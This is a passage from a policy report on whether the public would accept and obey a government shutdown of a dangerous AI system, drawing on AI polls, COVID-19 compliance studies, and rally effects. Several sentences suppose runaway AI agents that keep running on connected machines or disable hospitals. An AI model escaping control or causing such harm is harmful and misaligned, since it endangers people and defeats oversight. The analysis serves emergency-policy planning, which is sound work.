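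In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements mostly changed the minds of people who had started out with the opposite view, so opinions moved closer together. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country.

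Persuading people did not make them more willing to act. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered the share willing to sign any petition by about 3 percentage points, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

These results are mildly reassuring because they suggest that public argument about AI does not automatically split people into hostile camps. But the politician in the experiment had no party, and in a real emergency people would know the speaker's party. Verasight's experiment, in which adding Bernie Sanders' name to a policy reduced Republican support for it, is a better guide to that situation. The statements in the first experiment also dealt with jobs, not an AI system out of control, and people read them only once. After a serious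 incident, politicians would repeat their messages daily, so the effects might last longer.

### Why polls may overstate acceptance

Most of the popular proposals were presented to respondents without drawbacks. Support was between 82% and 86% for AIPI's three agree-or-disagree statements, which mentioned none, and between 55% and 71% for the eight proposals that came with arguments from supporters and opponents. The proposals differed in other ways too, so the arguments can't explain all of the drop. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, which probably inflated the first set of figures.

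A plan to develop shared safety standards with other countries was the least popular of the eight, with support from 55% of voters and 49% of Republicans. The argument against it included a warning that China would continue developing AI without restrictions. The forced choices, by contrast, were worded more favorably to regulation than AIPI's report implies. The report says the poll paired each option with its strongest objection, but the safeguards option mentioned protection against bioweapons and no costs, while the no-regulation option mentioned no benefits.

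*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll in September saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. This split is probably a better guide to support for halting frontier training than AIPI's poll, in which 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, because opponents in a real debate would certainly bring up competition with China.

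It is less helpful for judging whether people would accept the withdrawal of a service. Users would feel that loss personally and immediately, but AIPI's questions did not name a service that would go offline or say for how long. Verasight came closer to asking about an actual order when it asked who should settle a safety dispute, and just under half chose the government.

Concrete details can push opinion in either direction. *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, a May 2026 interview study by the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies, found that voters leaned against the use of AI in war. But when interviewers described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people supported that use than opposed it. Similarly, some people who like the idea of an off switch might object to losing a product they use, while others who dislike regulation in principle might demand a shutdown after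 watching an AI system disable a hospital. Hypothetical polls can therefore overstate or understate support, though they lean towards overstating it because they leave out what people would have to give up.

The organisations behind some of these polls also have a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions. AIPI's work includes educating policymakers and the public about AI policy, according to *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), another of its poll releases. Sponsors can influence results through their choice of questions even if they report the answers honestly. AIPI publishes its full wording, so outsiders can criticise it. Advocacy alone cannot account for the high numbers, because university pollsters have found similar support. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 86% of Americans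 supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

Few voters give AI much weight, which is another reason for caution. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some of the 27% may have answered without much thought, and others may have felt that they could do nothing. Either way, party leaders can more easily change opinions that people rarely think about, and members of Congress have less to fear from voters if they ignore such opinions. The poll took place before the Hugging Face breach and the September call for a slowdown, so AI may since have become more important to voters.

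In a study by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about automation and AI, but only about 3% went on to sign one. Part of the drop occurred because the link came at the end of the survey and led to another website. Signing a petition also takes more initiative than tolerating a suspended model, so the 3% doesn't estimate how many people would put up with a shutdown. It is more useful as a warning to a government that few supporters may act to defend a shutdown order if a company sues or Congress moves to repeal it.

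Pollsters would learn more by describing an incident, naming the service the government wants to switch off, and saying how long it would be unavailable. They could then tell a random half of respondents that the president had given the order and the other half that a technical agency had. Comparing the two groups within each party would show how much approval of the measure depends on who ordered it.

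## Does party loyalty change who obeys an emergency order?

Polls about AI restrictions measure reactions to hypothetical orders, but the COVID-19 pandemic shows how people responded to real ones. In the spring of 2020, most American states ordered residents to stay at home to slow the spread of the virus, while millions of phones recorded where their owners went. Republicans complied somewhat less than Democrats. A smaller body of evidence suggests that supporters of both parties took fewer precautions when the other party governed their state. Both effects were modest in the first weeks, when most people in each party did what officials asked.

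### What phones recorded

In *Polarization and public health*, Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count weekly visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other places between 27 January and 12 July 2020. They sorted counties by Donald Trump's 2016 vote share. In February, visits followed the same trend in Republican and Democratic counties. In March, they began to fall further in Democratic counties, and the gap lasted at least until early July.

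We can't infer much about party loyalty from that pattern alone. Democrats are more likely to live in dense cities, which the virus hit hardest at first, and in places that ordered people home early. Jobs matter too, because an accountant can work from home and a meat packer can't. Each of these is a possible confounder, a factor that is correlated with party and also affects behaviour, so its effect looks like an effect of party.

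Allcott and colleagues compared counties in the same state and week to remove the effect of differences in state policy. They also adjusted for local cases and deaths, population density, age, income, occupations and weather. The gap between Republican and Democratic counties shrank but remained. In the week of 6 April, when Americans moved around least, a county where Trump had won 81% of the vote had 11.5% more visits than a comparable county where he had won 41%. By the week of 11 May, the difference was 15.2%. There was no such gap in 2019 after the same adjustments, so Republican counties are probably not just busier every spring.

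County figures can't show who made the extra visits, since Democrats live in Republican counties too. The researchers also surveyed 2,000 adults in early April. After similar adjustments, strong Democrats said they had cut their contact by 72.1%, and strong Republicans by 67.8%. The two groups differed more in their beliefs about risk. Strong Democrats put the chance of catching the virus within a month without any distancing at 60.5%, and strong Republicans at 49.6%.

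Some of that disagreement may have been insincere, because people sometimes give pollsters the answer that flatters their party. To check, Allcott and colleagues asked respondents to predict the number of new cases in April and offered a random half a chance to win money for accuracy. The money did not narrow the gap between the parties' predictions, so they probably did disagree about the danger. This matters for AI because Democrats and Republicans may already be moving apart on how serious its risks are. If people act on the danger they perceive, voters who approve equally of an order could still differ in how carefully they follow it.

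*Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes* covers the same months with a different sample of 15 million phones a day. It reports that counties that voted for Trump distanced 14% less between March and May than counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap remained even while stay-at-home orders were in force.

### Does it matter which party gives the order?

How much people move reflects fear and habit as well as obedience. In *Who Do You Trust?*, Goldstein and Wiedemann (2021) tried to isolate the response to the orders themselves. States issued orders in different weeks, and several issued none between 1 January and 19 April, the period studied. Using a difference-in-differences design, they compared the change in movement in counties that had just come under an order with the change over the same weeks in counties that had not. If movement in the two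 groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths, the extra fall in counties under an order is the effect of that order.

By this measure, an order cut the distance people travelled by 24%, or by 45% when larger counties were given more weight. The reduction was 11% to 12% smaller for each additional 10 points of Republican vote share. But the difference between Republican and Democratic counties was only about half as large where a Republican governor had given the order.

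That last result suggests that people obey their own side more readily, but it is not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Goldstein and Wiedemann call all their partisan comparisons descriptive, not causal. The timing of the orders helps them estimate an order's effect, but they have no comparable way to isolate the effect of a county's partisanship. Republican and Democratic counties had also begun to diverge in the week before the orders.

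Grossman, Kim and colleagues (2020) found nearly the opposite in *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors’ recommendations for COVID-19 prevention*. They studied governors' advice, which usually came before any order. They recorded the date of each governor's first tweet encouraging people to stay at home, then measured how long the median phone in each of 3,100 counties spent at home each day in March.

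A governor's first recommendation increased time at home by an average of 10.4 minutes a day, about as much as a formal order did. The increase was 21.2 minutes in counties that Clinton had won and 10.0 in counties that Trump had won. Nearly all of that gap came from states with Republican governors, where the increase was 28.6 minutes in the typical Democratic county and 3.7 in the typical Republican county. Under Democratic governors, Republican and Democratic counties responded about equally.

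Having a Republican governor was therefore associated with a narrower partisan gap in one study and a wider one in the other. The studies' different measures may explain part of the conflict. Goldstein and Wiedemann looked at distance travelled after an order, up to the middle of April, while Grossman and colleagues looked at time spent at home after a recommendation in March. The typical Republican governor also tweeted the recommendation only a day before issuing an order, while the typical Democrat did so six or seven days before, so the effects of the Republicans' recommendations are harder to separate from those of their orders. Six Republican governors sent no such tweet in March.

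Grossman and colleagues suggest that Democrats may have taken a Republican governor's warning as a sign that the danger was real, because the governor was breaking with the party. In early March, Trump and much of the right-leaning media were playing down the virus. People might generally discount an order from the other party and still give extra weight to an opponent who speaks against that party's line.

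The effect on the governor's own voters was weaker. In a later summary of the research, PDRI-DevLab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, called Republican governors "especially persuasive", which holds for Democratic-leaning counties. Averaged over all counties, however, a Republican governor's recommendation added 5.6 minutes at home, compared with 12.8 for a Democrat's.

### What close elections add

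All these comparisons are limited because researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Voters choose their governors, so states with a Republican governor differ from states with a Democratic one in many ways. People who live among a large majority of the other party may also be unusual, for example because they are more contrarian than most, or because they moved from elsewhere and have fewer ties to their neighbours.

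Cornelson and Miloucheva (2020), in *Political polarization, social fragmentation, and cooperation during a pandemic*, dealt with this by focusing on 12 states where the Republican candidate for governor had received between 47.5% and 52.5% of the vote. A slightly different campaign could have changed the winner in any of these states, so the party in power was partly a matter of luck. The Democratic-led and Republican-led states in this group should therefore be more alike than those in the country as a whole.

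In the last week of March 2020, they surveyed 1,041 people in those states who regularly voted for one of the two parties. They asked respondents which precautions they were taking more often than usual, such as washing their hands, staying at home and cancelling travel. The averages were as follows.

| Precautions taken | Democratic governor | Republican governor |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 3.4 | 3.2 |
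| Republicans | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Republicans took fewer precautions overall, but supporters of each party took about 0.2 fewer in states where the other party was in power. After adjusting for age, education, race and sex, the difference was 0.18 precautions, or 5% to 6% of the average. This pattern is hard to explain by local conditions, because a serious outbreak, a dense population or a large number of office jobs would tend to push supporters of both parties in the same direction.

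The usual explanations accounted for little of this effect. All 12 governors had urged people to stay at home. People living under the other party's governor considered distancing just as important as others did, and they had seen no more information that cast doubt on it. They trusted the state government less, but that explained only a small part of the effect. Cornelson and Miloucheva concluded that people were less willing to cooperate when the request came from the other party. They reached this conclusion by ruling out alternatives, so a cause they did not measure could still be responsible.

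With only 12 states, other differences between the Democratic-run and Republican-run ones may not have averaged out. The researchers did not adjust for occupation or density, so if Democrats in Democratic-run states were more likely to have jobs they could do from home than Democrats in Republican-run states, the result would look like party loyalty. Local infection is less of a concern, because adjusting for each state's case rate did not change the findings. The respondents were online workers, younger and better educated than the public, and they reported their own behaviour.

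The effect was also weakest on the most important measure, actual trips. People whose governor was from the opposing party were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have cancelled travel and 3.7 points less likely to say they were staying at home more. But the difference in reported non-essential trips over the previous 48 hours was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. A separate analysis of 43 states found a large, abrupt change in cancelled travel at the point where the Republican vote passes 50%, but none in staying at home.

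The effect appeared in states with the most affective polarization, where supporters of the two parties disliked each other most. Unexpectedly, it was smaller among the people in the sample who expressed the most dislike. The published version, *Political polarization and cooperation during a pandemic* (Cornelson and Miloucheva, 2022), reports that the effect occurred mainly among moderates in polarized states and was strongest where the state had acted forcefully. The earlier paper suggests that people may be reacting more to the hostility they perceive in their opponents than to their own. If so, a government could not identify the people most likely to ignore an order by looking for the partisans who most dislike the other party.

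The estimated opposite-party effect was an increase of around 1% in COVID-19 cases. Evidence from close elections makes it more credible that the party in power affects compliance, but the effect is small.

### The gap and the level

A partisan gap in compliance doesn't show how many people in either group obeyed. It is easy to confuse the gap with the level of compliance, and Cornelson and Miloucheva's survey shows how much this mistake can matter.

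In states with a Democratic governor, 94.0% of Democrats and 83.7% of Republicans said they were staying at home more than usual, a gap of about 10 points. Republicans were nearly three times as likely as Democrats to carry on as before (about 16% compared with 6%), but more than four in five had changed their behaviour at the request of a governor they probably hadn't voted for.

Staying at home "more than usual" is an easy test to pass. On the stricter measure, 24 of the 100 Democrats and 31 of the 100 Republicans had gone out in the previous two days for something other than work, groceries or a doctor. If the Republicans had behaved like the Democrats, the total would have fallen only from 55 to 48. Most of the people who broke the guidance did so for reasons unrelated to the difference between the parties, and a campaign aimed only at Republicans would have missed the Democrats among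 them.

The phone data show a similar pattern. By the week of 6 April, people nationwide were making 36 visits for every 100 they had made in late January. Allcott and colleagues found an 11.5% difference between strongly Republican and Democratic-leaning counties, which amounts to about 4 visits, compared with the overall drop of 64. Five weeks later, visits had recovered to about 50 and the difference had grown to between 7 and 8. The gap between counties was still much smaller than the overall drop, but it grew as compliance declined.

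High compliance early in the Covid-19 pandemic did not last among Republicans. *The Emergent Partisan Gap in Social Distancing*, by Fleming-Wood, Margalit and Schaffner, used polls taken almost weekly from March 2020. By the end of April, 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said they wore masks, up from less than a quarter of Americans a month earlier. In May, Republicans began to relax their precautions, even in states that had not reopened, while Democrats did not. On a combined scale of six precautions, Republicans in May and early June scored 14 points lower than Democrats of similar age, education and location.

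By July, 86% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans said they wore a mask every time they went out and might meet other people, according to an NBC News poll cited in *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy*. Some of the fall among Republicans must come from the poll's stricter question, but by that standard most were no longer complying. Fatigue and declining trust may explain part of such changes, though they have more to do with the passage of time than with party.

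National averages can also hide places where an order has almost no effect. When Grossman and colleagues gave more weight to populous counties, they found no detectable response to the governor's message in counties where Trump had led by more than 40 points. A virus can keep circulating in such places while most of the country stays home.

### Hurricane Irma

COVID-19 may have been an unusually partisan emergency. Managed Healthcare Executive's *COVID-19 Revealed Record-High Political Divides in Public Health* (2025) describes research that found much wider political divisions over COVID-19 than over earlier outbreaks. Storms are a useful comparison because people do not have to give up their freedom for months, and those who ignore a warning bear most of the risk themselves.

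*Political Storms* (Long, Chen and Rohla, 2020) estimates that 34% of likely Trump voters left their homes before Hurricane Irma hit Florida on 10 September 2017, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the study used data from millions of smartphones and examined major storms in 2016 and 2017. It found no such gap in the earlier hurricanes.

The commentary had changed shortly before Irma arrived, when conservative media figures, including the radio host Rush Limbaugh, cast doubt on hurricane warnings. According to an early abstract of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The polarization of hurricane opinion?* (2019), how people voted predicted whether they evacuated only after those dismissals had spread.

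This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of Republican and Democratic counties, because the gap persisted when the researchers compared likely Trump and Clinton voters living within 150 metres of each other, who faced nearly the same wind and flood risk. The earlier storms help rule out lasting differences, such as one group having more money for hotels or more relatives inland. Any alternative explanation would need to involve something that changed just before Irma and affected one group of neighbours more than the other. However, the researchers had to infer how people voted, so some people will be in the wrong group.

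Here, most people in both groups stayed put. That doesn't mean most people disobeyed. The National Hurricane Center had put about 73% of Floridians under a hurricane watch or warning, neither of which is an order to leave.

Republicans held both the presidency and the governorship of Florida at the time, so the gap can't have come from a refusal to obey the other party. An elite cue from a broadcaster was apparently enough to cause the gap, even with listeners' own safety at stake. A president who orders an AI shutdown could face the same problem if popular commentators on the president's side dismiss the incident as a hoax.

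Messages from politicians and broadcasters probably don't explain the whole partisan gap, though. Describing an experiment that simulated a pandemic, Hafenbrädl (2026) argues that Democratic and Republican voters also differ in how they approach risk and social responsibility. That difference would remain even if everyone sent the same message.

### Is this only an American pattern?

Italy had a similar division in 2020, although not between two large parties. *Political orientation and adherence to social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Barbieri and Bonini, 2021) used location data to compare provinces. Those leaning towards extreme right-wing parties complied less, and those with many protest votes "virtually disregarded" the distancing orders. Provinces more supportive of those in power complied more. Like the American county studies, this one compares places that differ in many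 ways besides politics, although it adjusted for cases, deaths, hospital beds and economic conditions.

A systematic review, *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found only nine eligible studies of polarization and health behaviour. All nine observed people at a single point in time. Four came from the United States and the rest from Europe, so it would be unwise to apply the American figures to a shutdown in India or Brazil.

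### Which findings carry over to AI?

If a government orders millions of people to do something themselves, such as delete an AI agent from their home computers, it should expect less compliance from people who doubt the danger and some reluctance from supporters of whichever party is out of power. It should also expect that in some areas hardly anyone will respond.

The percentages won't carry over to an AI emergency. Staying at home protected the person who did it, and in Allcott and colleagues' model, people weigh their own risk of infection against the pleasure of going out. Someone who deletes an AI agent would mostly be protecting strangers, which is a weaker motive. But deleting a program takes minutes, while a lockdown lasts weeks. Nobody has measured which difference matters more.

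Whether partisans obey an emergency order could depend as much on the kind of incident as on the order itself. *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) found that Republican partisanship was associated with more movement as COVID-19 rules became stricter, but with less movement as deaths rose. These are correlations, and the two effects are hard to separate because a state's rules often tightened as its deaths rose. If the pattern is real, Republicans would be more likely to cooperate after an AI failure that had visibly killed people than after one like the Hugging Face breach, where the restriction would be easier to see than the harm.

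An AI emergency could also require higher compliance than the pandemic did. Every person who stayed home in 2020 reduced the spread of the virus a little, so 70% compliance achieved a great deal. If a runaway AI system could keep running on any machine that stayed connected, 70% might achieve very little, and even the 178 out of 200 in the survey example would leave 22 machines running. For such a measure, a gap of a few points between the parties hardly matters, because compliance would be too low in both.

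If a government withdraws a popular service, party loyalty could affect which users look for a substitute, because people who think the danger is made up have less reason to wait. This is an inference from the partisan gap in beliefs about COVID-19, and none of these researchers studied anything similar.

No study described here examined whether companies resist a government because of its party, so most of the findings are little help with an order that only firms must obey. The result that advice had as much effect as orders may have a parallel in OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in June 2026 after only a request. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reasons to comply that a household lacks.

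Party is also linked to how officials issue emergency orders, a finding that applies even when the public has nothing to do. *The Politics of Pandemics* shows that Democratic governors were faster and more likely than Republican governors to adopt stay-at-home orders. Republican governors also often kept their restrictions for less time, according to Courtemanche, Garuccio and colleagues (2021) in *Chance elections, social distancing restrictions, and KENTUCKY’s early COVID-19 experience*. They study Kentucky, where a Democrat had replaced a Republican governor just before the virus was discovered, although Republicans easily won every other statewide race. The governor's election was so close that a few thousand votes could have changed who decided on the state's restrictions.

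As in 2020, party could affect whether officials issue an order at all, in this case to shut down a frontier model. The effect might not run in the same direction, since the Trump administration issued the order against Anthropic's models. But one president, rather than fifty governors, would probably make the decision, so a president who did not believe in the danger could prevent a shutdown that most voters in both parties would have accepted.

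## Does a crisis unite a divided public, and for how long?

A president who ordered an AI shutdown could win approval even from people who voted for the other party, a response known as a rally effect. The rally after the attacks of 11 September 2001 lasted for months, but most have been smaller and shorter. As COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020, trust in government rose in several European countries but fell in the United States.

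### Why people rally

Political scientists have two main explanations. The first is that people under threat turn to the national institutions that might protect them, and care less than usual about which party is in charge. *Coping with the COVID‐19 pandemic through institutional trust* (Roccato, Colloca and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,070 Italian adults three times, found some support for this. Rising trust in institutions was associated with lower anxiety, so that trust may have helped frightened people cope.

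The second explanation is that opposition leaders say little or offer their support early in a crisis, because they know less than the government does and don't want to look disloyal. Their voters then hear almost no criticism from people they trust, and approval of the government rises until the critics speak up again. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown*, a study of New Zealand, cites research showing that even opposition politicians become more supportive of the government after a terrorist attack.

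The explanations lead to different predictions about an AI incident that people blame on an American company. If fear drives the rally, the result depends on whether voters feel threatened and whether they see the government as their protector. Suhay, Soni and colleagues note in *Americans’ Trust in Government and Health Behaviors during the COVID-19 Pandemic* that trust tends to fall when a government fails to prevent or manage a crisis, but can rise when the government seems to protect people from an external threat. Voters could see a swarm of runaway AI agents as either a government failure or an external threat. They might welcome a president who confronts the company, or ask why the government let it run such a test.

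If the rally depends on critics staying silent, the outlook is worse, because opposition politicians have no patriotic reason to hold back when a domestic firm is at fault, especially if the president has championed its industry. Neither party held back in the September 2026 argument over a slowdown, though politicians might behave differently if an AI system were disabling hospitals.

### After 11 September 2001

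Shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, 51% of Americans approved of George W. Bush's performance as president. Approval then jumped 35 points to 86%, the largest rise Gallup had ever measured, and reached 90% on 21 and 22 September. Most Democrats must have approved of the Republican president at that point. If they made up a third of the public, the total could reach 90% only if at least 70% of them approved.

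Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002) reports that Bush's approval rating stayed within five points of its peak for 16 weeks. A year after the peak it was 66%, still well above where it had started. It fell by an average of about six points every three months, but most of the fall came after the first 16 weeks.

Other presidents kept their high ratings for much less time. George H. W. Bush's approval rose 18 points at the start of the Gulf War in 1991, the second-largest jump on record, and later reached 89%. Gallup found that it stayed near that level for three weeks before a long decline into the 30s. John F. Kennedy's approval reached 83% shortly after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, but stayed there for less than a week. His case suggests that a president can be briefly popular just after the government's own failure.

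Americans also blamed people at home in 2001. Almost eight in ten told Gallup that airport security deserved a great deal or a moderate amount of blame for the September 11 attacks, and private contractors did most of the screening at the time. So people can be angry at a domestic industry and still rally around the president. But in 2001 a foreign enemy had killed nearly 3,000 people. After an AI incident, the negligent company might be the only human culprit, leaving voters with nobody abroad to unite against.

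Presidential approval is also an imperfect guide to support for emergency measures. Someone can approve of how a president handles a crisis and still object to a particular order, and the 2001 approval figures don't show how many people held both views.

### Did lockdowns win support, or did fear?

*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) examines how support changed when governments imposed severe restrictions early in the pandemic. It uses an online survey that ran in 15 Western European countries from 2 March to 3 April. Seven of those countries began national lockdowns during that time: Austria, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. Some people happened to answer just before their country's lockdown and others just after, and the two groups were similar in age, education and political interest.

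Survey respondents who answered after the lockdown were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president. Their trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher by about 3% of the full scale. Left–right views didn't change. Bol and colleagues concluded that people had understood why lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments responsible. The researchers doubted that the health crisis itself had caused a rally in support, because support did not rise significantly with the number of deaths or as the days passed.

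In *Political Trust During the Covid-19 Pandemic*, Dominik Schraff disagreed, finding in Dutch survey data that trust rose because of growing infections rather than the lockdown. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* (Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen, 2023) describes his explanation as anxious citizens clinging to their political institutions "as a lifebuoy".

The two causes are hard to separate because governments imposed lockdowns just as infections were soaring. If trust was already rising with infections, people surveyed later would have been more trusting even without a lockdown. Bol and colleagues adjusted for deaths and for the date, but such adjustments are less reliable with only a few weeks of data. Another Dutch study, *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science* (Oude Groeniger, Noordzij and colleagues, 2021),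 supports Bol and colleagues. It used a difference-in-differences design and attributed the increase to the lockdown. The dispute remains open, and both causes may have contributed.

For AI, it matters whether crises raise support because people reward decisive action or because they are afraid. If people reward decisive action, a government could gain support by shutting down a dangerous system, but the action might have to be drastic. Bol and colleagues found that closing schools and workplaces had no effect on political support, so suspending one company's model might not have any either. If fear is the cause, support would depend on the public seeing the danger, and it could disappear soon after a successful shutdown because people would no longer fear the system.

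The survey ended at most three weeks after any of the lockdowns began, so it can't show how long the gains lasted. The gains also varied by country. Bor and colleagues cite a comparison of Austria and France, which found that trust in government rose much less in France, where the response to the pandemic was more polarized. Even in Austria, trust was close to normal again within a few months.

*‘Citizens’ Attitudes Under Covid19’, a cross-country panel survey of public opinion* also found large differences among the 11 democracies it covers. Satisfaction with the government's handling of the crisis was very high in Australia, New Zealand and Austria, middling in the United States, France and Italy, and low in Brazil and Poland. However, even a weak or unpopular government can benefit from a crisis. *The early COVID-19 pandemic and democratic attitudes* (Lupu and Zechmeister, 2021) found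 that the start of the pandemic in Haiti increased approval of a president who was struggling to keep order.

### What happened to Americans' trust

Suhay and colleagues tracked American opinion through 28 surveys, with 29,671 respondents in total, from 20 March to late October 2020. Respondents said how much they trusted different parts of government to look out for their family's interests. Compared with its starting level, trust in the federal government fell by 29%, in state governments by 20% and in local governments by 15%. Trust in local health officials and health workers fell by 8%, but that figure covers only April to August.

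Trust in the federal and state governments fell fastest in the spring, with the largest drop between the first two surveys. Any American rally was fading almost as soon as these surveys began. Republicans, the president's own party, trusted the federal government more than Democrats did throughout, but their trust fell more steeply, perhaps because it started higher.

Suhay and colleagues can't be sure that disappointment with the government's performance caused the decline. Trust in federal and state governments was lower where case rates were higher, which fits that explanation. But mask mandates and business reopenings were also both associated with lower trust, so governments may have lost trust whether they tightened or relaxed the rules.

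The erosion also occurred outside the United States. Bor and colleagues interviewed the same people in Denmark, Hungary, Italy and the United States three times in 2020, in April, June and December. Several, but not all, measures of support for the political system fell over those eight months. Support tended to fall among people who felt more burdened by the pandemic than before. People's sense of solidarity with one another showed no consistent trend.

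Germany's rally lasted longer but didn't permanently raise trust. According to the University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust*, trust in political institutions surged in the pandemic's first year and then declined considerably. Trust in the police and the print media also fell and didn't return to its pre-pandemic level until spring 2023.

### Did people tire of the rules?

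People can lose trust in a government and still do as it asks, so researchers also tracked behaviour. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) used 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries in Europe, Asia and North America (excluding the United States) and phone location data from 124 countries. The study adjusted for how strict the rules were at each point, so that people who went out more because a ban had ended would not count as less compliant.

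The table shows how behaviour had changed, on a five-point scale, compared with the first month of restrictions.

| Behaviour | After 5 to 6 months | After 7 to 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Physical distancing declined for about half a year and then rose slightly, while mask wearing rose throughout. Distancing declined among men and women, young and old, and in countries at every income level. The combined survey measure showed a 15% decline, so people kept up most of their initial effort, but the phone data showed a much larger drop.

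A likely reason for the contrast is that wearing a mask takes little effort and people get used to it, while staying away from friends gets harder over time. The review *To what extent is alcohol consumption in social gatherings associated with observance* cites a US study with a similar pattern, in which compliance fell in every region between early April and late November 2020, most of all for distancing.

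Experts disagree about whether "pandemic fatigue" explains the fall in compliance. The World Health Organization warned that people were losing the motivation to follow the rules. When the British and Swedish governments assumed that the public would tire, some behavioural scientists objected that there was no good evidence for this. Petherick and colleagues say that fatigue is one plausible cause among several. People may also have responded to changes in the risk, in enforcement or in the burden of complying. Financial pressure alone is not a convincing explanation, because compliance did not fall faster in poor countries than in rich ones.

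The strongest evidence that fatigue is real comes from *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, which draws on surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. People who felt more worn out by the recommendations said they followed them less, though this could be only because people who dislike rules both complain about them and break them. But in an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel less motivated reduced their intention to comply. The experiment measured intentions rather than behaviour, so it does not show how much fatigue mattered in practice.

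By contrast, *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* found no steady decline in support or compliance among 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022. Support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of policy, while compliance was mostly stable. Fatigue alone would have made both keep falling. However, the study began about nine months into the pandemic, after the decline that Petherick and colleagues observed, so the people most prone to fatigue may already have tired.

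The duration of emergency measures seems to affect public approval. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people found a longer lockdown less acceptable, while the extent of the restrictions made little difference. In the United States, support for distancing fell between April and June 2020 but was then stable until November, so support can settle at a lower level without collapsing.

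Compliance with an AI measure could resemble compliance with either distancing or masks. Deleting an AI agent is a single act, so people would have little to tire of, though they might later reinstall it. Losing a chatbot might become easier as users found other ways to work, but for a business that depended on it, the cost would grow every week.

### Trust in government, in scientists and in other people

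Governments with a trusting public should find it easier to keep a measure in place, but it matters whom people trust. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared infection rates in 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as income, altitude and season. Standard pandemic-preparedness scores did not predict infection rates, but higher trust in government and higher trust in other people were both associated with fewer infections.

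The researchers calculated that, if these links were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced global infections by 12.9%, and doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3%. Trust in science had no statistically significant link with infections.

Those percentages don't show how much a government would gain by building trust, because Bollyky and colleagues say they did not design the analysis to identify causes. Countries where people trust one another also tend to have less inequality and less corruption, and the researchers tested each factor separately, so they can't tell which one made the difference. They also did not find that people in trusting countries cut their movements more; only low corruption had that link. Trust was associated with higher vaccination rates, but an AI shutdown has no equivalent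 of a vaccine.

Petherick and colleagues provide more direct evidence about persistence. In 50 countries with suitable data, trust in institutions made no meaningful difference to how quickly distancing declined. Distancing declined more slowly where people trusted one another, though this too is a correlation. After six to seven months, visits to shops and leisure venues had risen by 15.5 percentage points more in countries where people trusted one another less. But the countries with more trust between people had begun with less distancing, so the slower decline only allowed them to catch up.

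Trust in strangers might help because staying home is worthwhile only if enough other people do the same. Giving up an AI tool might work similarly, since a firm that obeys will feel foolish if its competitors quietly keep using a copy. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also links higher trust in other people to fewer deaths. But *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review, mentions an American study in which more trusting counties could be less compliant if opposition to the rules was the dominant local view.

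Trust in a leader helps only if the leader supports the measure. In the surveys that Suhay and colleagues analysed, people with the most trust in local health officials and health workers were about 16 percentage points more likely to wear a mask than those with the least. For trust in state governments, the difference was 9 points. But people with the most trust in the federal government were 7 points less likely to wear a mask than those with the least. Trump led that government and often contradicted its health experts. These comparisons take account of party, but they can't show that trust caused the behaviour.

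Trust in scientists seems to have mattered more for individual behavior than the international comparison suggests. *Politicized pandemic shaped compliance with social distancing* (Caldwell, 2021) reports on an Ohio State University survey of 2,001 American adults in early May 2020. Those who trusted scientists distanced more, and those who trusted Trump distanced less. This is consistent with the international comparison, because a country's average trust in science may be a poor predictor of its infection rate even if people within the country who trust scientists behave differently from those who don't. The Ohio State result is only a correlation, and the participants were online volunteers.

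Trust may matter more as a crisis goes on and people become less afraid. The Loop's *Coronavirus restrictions* describes research in which trust made more difference to compliance among people who were less afraid, presumably because frightened people take precautions anyway. An AI incident that caused no visible harm would leave most people unafraid from the start. Unlike after a terrorist attack, the government could not rely on fear in the first week and would need people's trust instead.

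### How long could an AI shutdown rely on goodwill?

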